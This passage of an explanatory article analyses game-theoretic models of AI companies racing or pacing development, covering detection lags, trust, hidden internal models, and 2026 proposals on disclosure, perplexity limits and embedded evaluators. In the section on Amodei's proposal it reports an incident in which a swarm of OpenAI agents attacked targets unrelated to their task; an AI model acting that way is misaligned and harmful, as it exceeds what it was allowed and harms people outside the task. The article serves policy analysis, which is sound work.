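hazard ≥ growth rate of its profits from its own progress

The stopping threshold is the first point at which this holds for two level firms, each assuming that the other is about to stop. In one of the paper's examples, pulling ahead of an equally advanced rival increases a firm's profits at a rate of 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by about half in each unit of time, so it reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units. A firm whose rival had made no progress would stop after about 1.9 units, because it would have less of the market left to win.

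If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the leading firm in every equilibrium stops between these two points. Neither firm goes past the threshold, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. But visibility doesn't make this race safe. If the leading firm stops at 1.9, the accumulated hazard implies a 44% chance of disaster, and if it stops at 3.5, a 78% chance. Even a firm without competition would run the 44% risk, because firms in the model consider only their lost profits and not the harm to everyone else.

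### Why slow news can sustain endless racing

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. News arrives at rate ω, so the average detection lag is 1/ω. A firm that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

To isolate the effect of the delay, Fudenberg and Koh use an example in which both firms have already reached the stopping threshold. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β of 0.25. The hazard λ is constant at 1, and the firms discount future profits at a rate *r* of 0.1. Payoffs are multiples of a firm's current profit per unit of time:

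both firms stop now: 1/*r* = 10  
both race forever: 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) = 1.18  
one stops and the other never finds out: 1/(*r* + λ + β) = 0.74

A joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. But a firm that stops first gets that benefit only if its rival learns of the stop before a disaster happens. In the meantime, the firm's technology stops advancing, its rival takes its customers, and the hazard continues.

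| Average detection lag | Chance that the news arrives before a disaster | Payoff from stopping first | Payoff from racing forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 15 | 6% | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 33% | 3.24 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 8.90 | 1.18 |

Stopping first and racing forever are equally good at the critical news rate:

ω = *r*α/(λ − α + β)

In the example this is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15. If news travels more slowly, neither firm gains by being the only one to stop, so racing forever is an equilibrium, and in that equilibrium a disaster is certain. A joint stop at a date both firms expect is still an equilibrium.

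The critical rate is low in this example. Disaster arrives after one unit of time on average if the race continues, yet stopping first is worthwhile even if the news takes nearly 15 units on average. A 1-in-16 chance of being copied in time is enough, because a joint stop is much better than the race. Under the formula, firms need faster news when their own progress is more profitable (α) or when they discount the future more heavily (*r*). Slower news is enough when the hazard (λ) is higher or competition (β) is stronger, since both reduce the value of an endless race.

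Above the critical rate, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, as in the static game with visible safety. At an average lag of 0.1, the firm that stops second gets about 9.5 and the firm that stops first gets 8.9. Both firms can therefore pass the threshold while each waits for the other to stop. The wait can't last long if news is fast, because the firm that stops second gains only the extra profit it earns before the news arrives, while both risk everything for as long as neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with fast enough news, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

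### When faster news backfires

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop if stopping were in the rival's interest. *Racing to Ruin* then allows for a rival that never stops, which the paper calls a "crazy type". Trust is the belief that the rival is not of this type. The paper measures trust in odds, so odds of 0.09 mean a probability of 0.09/1.09, or about 8%.

Two rational firms can now coordinate either by both stopping at the same expected date without waiting for evidence, or by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows when it hears the news. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, but it also increases the temptation to cheat on a joint stop by racing on until the news confirms that the rival has stopped. The next table compares these options at odds of 0.09, using the same example.

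| News rate | Both stop together | Wait for confirmation that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

At a news rate of 0.3, each firm loses too much by waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped, so stopping together can be an equilibrium. Once the rate passes about 0.43, each firm prefers to wait, but if both wait, neither stops and there is no news to confirm. Neither firm gains by stopping first until the rate reaches about 1.79. Between these two rates, every equilibrium is an endless race, even though a joint stop is possible when news is slower.

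With these payoffs, however, faster news backfires only if each firm puts the probability that the other is rational between about 7% and 12%. If trust is higher, stopping first becomes viable before the joint stop fails. If the firms' pessimism is accurate, the backfire hardly matters, because a single firm that never stops is enough to cause the disaster. At odds of 0.09 that each firm is rational, the probability that both are is only 0.7%, so even a successful joint stop would almost never prevent the disaster. The backfire does real harm when both firms are willing to stop but each badly underestimates the chance that the other is.

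Less patient firms are vulnerable at higher levels of trust. If the discount rate in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the range moves to 22–36%, because a joint stop is then worth only 2.5 times as much as an endless race.

Passing the second threshold doesn't solve the problem either. The paper proves that the probability of two rational firms racing forever is then at most the square of the ratio of the required odds to the actual odds. At a news rate of 2, the required odds are 0.086 and this limit is 90%, and even with instant news it falls only to about 30%. The actual probability may be much lower, but these limits show that visibility does little to make up for trust this low.

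### Choosing a speed instead of stopping

AI companies can slow down without stopping and speed up again later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this with two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g*. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while the leading firm's capabilities are above the threshold, so the risk continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

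Pacing means advancing capability no faster than safety advances. Two firms that start level on the threshold pace by developing at speed *g*, and they race by developing at speed 1. Profits depend on capabilities in the same way as in the last example, through α and β. Take α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2, with a constant hazard of 0.75 above the threshold. If each firm had to commit to one speed forever, the payoffs would be as follows, with the row firm's payoff in each cell:

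| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| **Firm races** | 0.44 | 0.36 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both firms would race. But in the actual game, they can watch each other and respond. If its rival immediately races too, a firm that starts racing gets 0.36 instead of 0.44, which is less than the 0.40 it gets from pacing. Visible capability therefore sustains restraint by removing the gain from secretly starting to race.

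The paper finds three risk regions. For a constant hazard, their boundaries are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, which are 0.5 and 1 in the example.

| Hazard | Equilibria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but no lasting pacing | Both firms earn more from joint racing than from joint pacing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | Pacing pays if the rival paces too and would respond to racing |
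| Above 1 | Pacing, but no endless racing at full speed | Racing no longer pays even against a rival that never responds |

These results apply to Markov strategies, which depend only on the current positions of the firms and of safety. Transparency can't help in the lowest region. At a hazard of 0.4, the two firms would race even though a disaster is certain in the long run, because they discount the future heavily and bear none of the public's losses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that pacing would be easier to support if firms took those losses into account.

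In the middle region, a firm can't start pacing on its own if it expects its rival to race regardless. Establishing pacing there requires changing what the firms expect of each other as well as what they can see.

### How long internal models can stay hidden

The speed model can also include a fixed lag *L* between building a model internally and deploying it. The rival sees the model only at deployment, which is also when the model starts to generate profits and risk. A firm that secretly switches to full speed can gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices, and the rival's response can't erase that lead.

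With the numbers above, the payoff from breaking away is

*B*(*L*) = 0.444 − 0.081 × exp(−2.25*L*)

The payoff from abandoning pacing rises with the rival's response lag *L*, from 0.36 if the rival responds immediately towards 0.44 if it never responds. The payoff from pacing is 0.40. Setting the two payoffs equal gives exp(−2.25*L*) = 0.55, so the longest lag that sustains pacing is about 0.27.

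At that lag, a secret racer is 0.13 units further ahead than it would be if it had paced, which raises its profits by about 30%. The next table shows how the longest lag changes with the hazard.

| Hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Faster safety research can have the same effect as better monitoring. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the boundaries of the middle region fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A hazard of 0.75 then lies above both, so the firms can sustain pacing at any lag.

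These outcomes are only possible, because joint racing is also an equilibrium with any deployment lag. The paper's analysis of lags also uses Nash equilibrium, which doesn't test whether a firm would carry out every threat it makes. In the middle region, however, the threat to start racing is credible, because racing is the firm's best response once it detects a departure from pacing.

The numbers aren't forecasts of how many months a lab could safely keep a model secret. If a firm discounts future profits at 30% a year, then *r* = 3 means one unit of time is ten years, and the longest lag is 2.7 years. On the same scale, the profits of two racing firms would grow by only about 10% a year. The model also works only if firms discount the future faster than their joint profits grow, which may not be true of AI companies during a boom.

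### What a leader gives up by pacing

In the original model with public capabilities, a large lead makes the race safer because the leader can take more precautions without losing its lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a large lead makes the race less safe. Under the paper's pacing strategies, a follower develops at full speed until it catches up, so a leader that paces gives up its lead.

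Suppose the leader is on the safety threshold and the follower is a distance *G* behind. Relative to its current profit, the leader's payoff is 0.333 + 0.067 × exp(−6*G*) if it paces until the follower draws level and both then pace together, and 0.364 if it races forever. Pacing is better only if *G* is less than about 0.13, or equivalently if the leader's profits are less than about 1.5 times the follower's. A leader further ahead keeps racing, even though both firms can see everything.

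The two models give different results because a lead has a different use in each. In the original race, a team can give up some of its lead to be safer and still win the prize at the finish. In this model, the race has no finish, and the lead itself earns profits for as long as it lasts.

A rule that held both firms to speed *g* would suit the leader better, because the gap would never close. Measured against each firm's own current profit, with a gap of 0.1, the leader would get 0.40 under the rule and 0.37 if it let the follower catch up. The follower would get 0.40 under the rule and 0.47 by catching up. A speed limit and a capability limit can divide the gains quite differently, because a follower can catch up under a fixed ceiling but not under a speed limit that binds everyone equally.

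### The 2026 proposals to disclose internal progress

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He points to AI's growing role in building new AI and to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He proposes three steps. Companies would first give embedded evaluators employee-like access, then coordinate within democratic countries. Finally, governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states.

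Amodei's use of "pacing" is close to the economists' but less strict. He asks companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He doesn't want to halt training or technical progress, and in his November essay he called a stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. His proposal is therefore closer to the model in which firms choose a speed than to *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm can only stop for good.

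Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* supports this idea, because an evaluator who reports internal progress before deployment shortens the detection lag, so firms can sustain pacing in more cases.

But the lag shortens only if the information reaches rivals. METR, an outside evaluation group, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and state whether its findings depended on redacted material.

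The redactions suggest that real evidence of a company's progress often also reveals how to make the same progress, which the models leave out. For pacing, though, a rival mainly needs to know how fast the company is moving, and redacted evidence can still show this. According to AP (2026), the analysis found Anthropic developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the companies had been following the models' pacing strategies, that news would have given rivals a reason to speed up. METR also stresses that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even observers inside a company can't measure its speed as precisely as the models assume.

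Companies have also begun to publish such information themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. A lab could improve its oversight without slowing down, so oversight is a separate safety choice. The other two measures are more informative about speed and resources.

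### Sharing a measure of capability

Firms can pace each other only if they have a common measure of their progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text. Lower loss means better prediction, and perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. He published OpenAI's own figures and acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but he judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

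A detection lag matters more than it used to because OpenAI's models are improving faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A three-month delay would have hidden an improvement of about 0.006 before the change and about 0.04 after it. Their chart also includes an internal OpenAI model, so Pachocki's disclosure covers more than the systems customers can use.

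The deployment lag also complicates Anthropic's pause on the general release of new advanced models. This pause is a visible precaution, but if development continues inside the company, the pause widens the gap between what Anthropic has and what others can observe, which lengthens the detection lag.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This resembles a safety threshold that rises as safety research succeeds. A follower could still advance to the limit, so the rule would not lock in the leader's advantage.

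Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One drawback is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

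In the model's terms, a company could then race along a path its rivals weren't measuring. They would see it pacing itself while its actual capability rose.

Comparing companies is difficult too. The LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens, the pieces of text a model predicts one at a time. If two models each have a total loss of 100 on the same passage, they predict it equally well, but a model that splits it into 20 tokens has a loss of 5 per token, while one that splits it into 25 has a loss of 4. Comparing loss per token would therefore make Anthropic look closer to any fixed limit than it is. Comparing total loss on the same passage would avoid this particular error.

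Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text worse than other models of similar ability. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, and harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case, but they prefer other pacing proposals.

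### Objections to pacing by the companies

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race down, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had responded favourably to the proposal.

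This suspicion has some basis in the speed model, where a uniform speed limit preserves the leader's advantage. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites other critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Pacing could still reduce the risk, but both points give followers a reason to reject a speed limit that they might accept if it let them catch up first.

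Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers Amodei's "Race to the Top" argument by pointing out that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which induces others to race. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, so he does not think the example it sets is worth the additional racing. His objection matters for the models because advancing is the source of danger in them, even when a company advances quickly to set an example.

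### How far the models carry over

Both papers assume that the firms know the hazard and agree on it, but disagreement alone can end pacing. In the speed example, a firm that believes the hazard is 0.75 expects 0.40 from joint pacing and 0.36 from joint racing, so it prefers joint pacing. A rival that believes the hazard is 0.4 expects 0.42 from racing and would race even if it could see every internal model. Evidence about the risk might settle their disagreement, but better information about capabilities would not.

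There are also only two firms, and their payoffs are identical. In reality, one developer may depend on AI revenue while another has other businesses, or one may be a state that has military reasons to fear falling behind. The upper limit on development when news is instant also holds for more than two firms. But in both models the most advanced firm determines the hazard, so if every firm but one paces, the remaining firm can still cause the disaster.

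Whether stopping removes the danger is another open question. Fudenberg and Koh consider a variant in which the hazard persists after both firms have stopped. The incentive to stop then depends on how quickly the hazard is growing, not on its level. In their example with a constant hazard of 1, neither firm would ever stop, even with instant news, because stopping would no longer make either of them safer. A higher constant hazard would not make them stop either, since it would only leave them with less to lose.

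The speed model avoids this by letting safety catch up, but it assumes that safety advances at a fixed speed. Amodei argues that pausing made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the problems of powerful AI, and that slowing down is useful today because current models are so informative. If he is right, the speed of safety research depends partly on how capable AI models are and on whether companies use the extra time for that research, and the speed model leaves out both factors.

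Finally, the formula assumes that a firm's maximum speed does not increase as its hidden models become more capable. But the 2026 debate is largely about AI that accelerates its own development. If a secret model helps to build its successor, a firm that races in secret gains more than *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival finds out, so the longest lag that sustains pacing is shorter than the formula gives.
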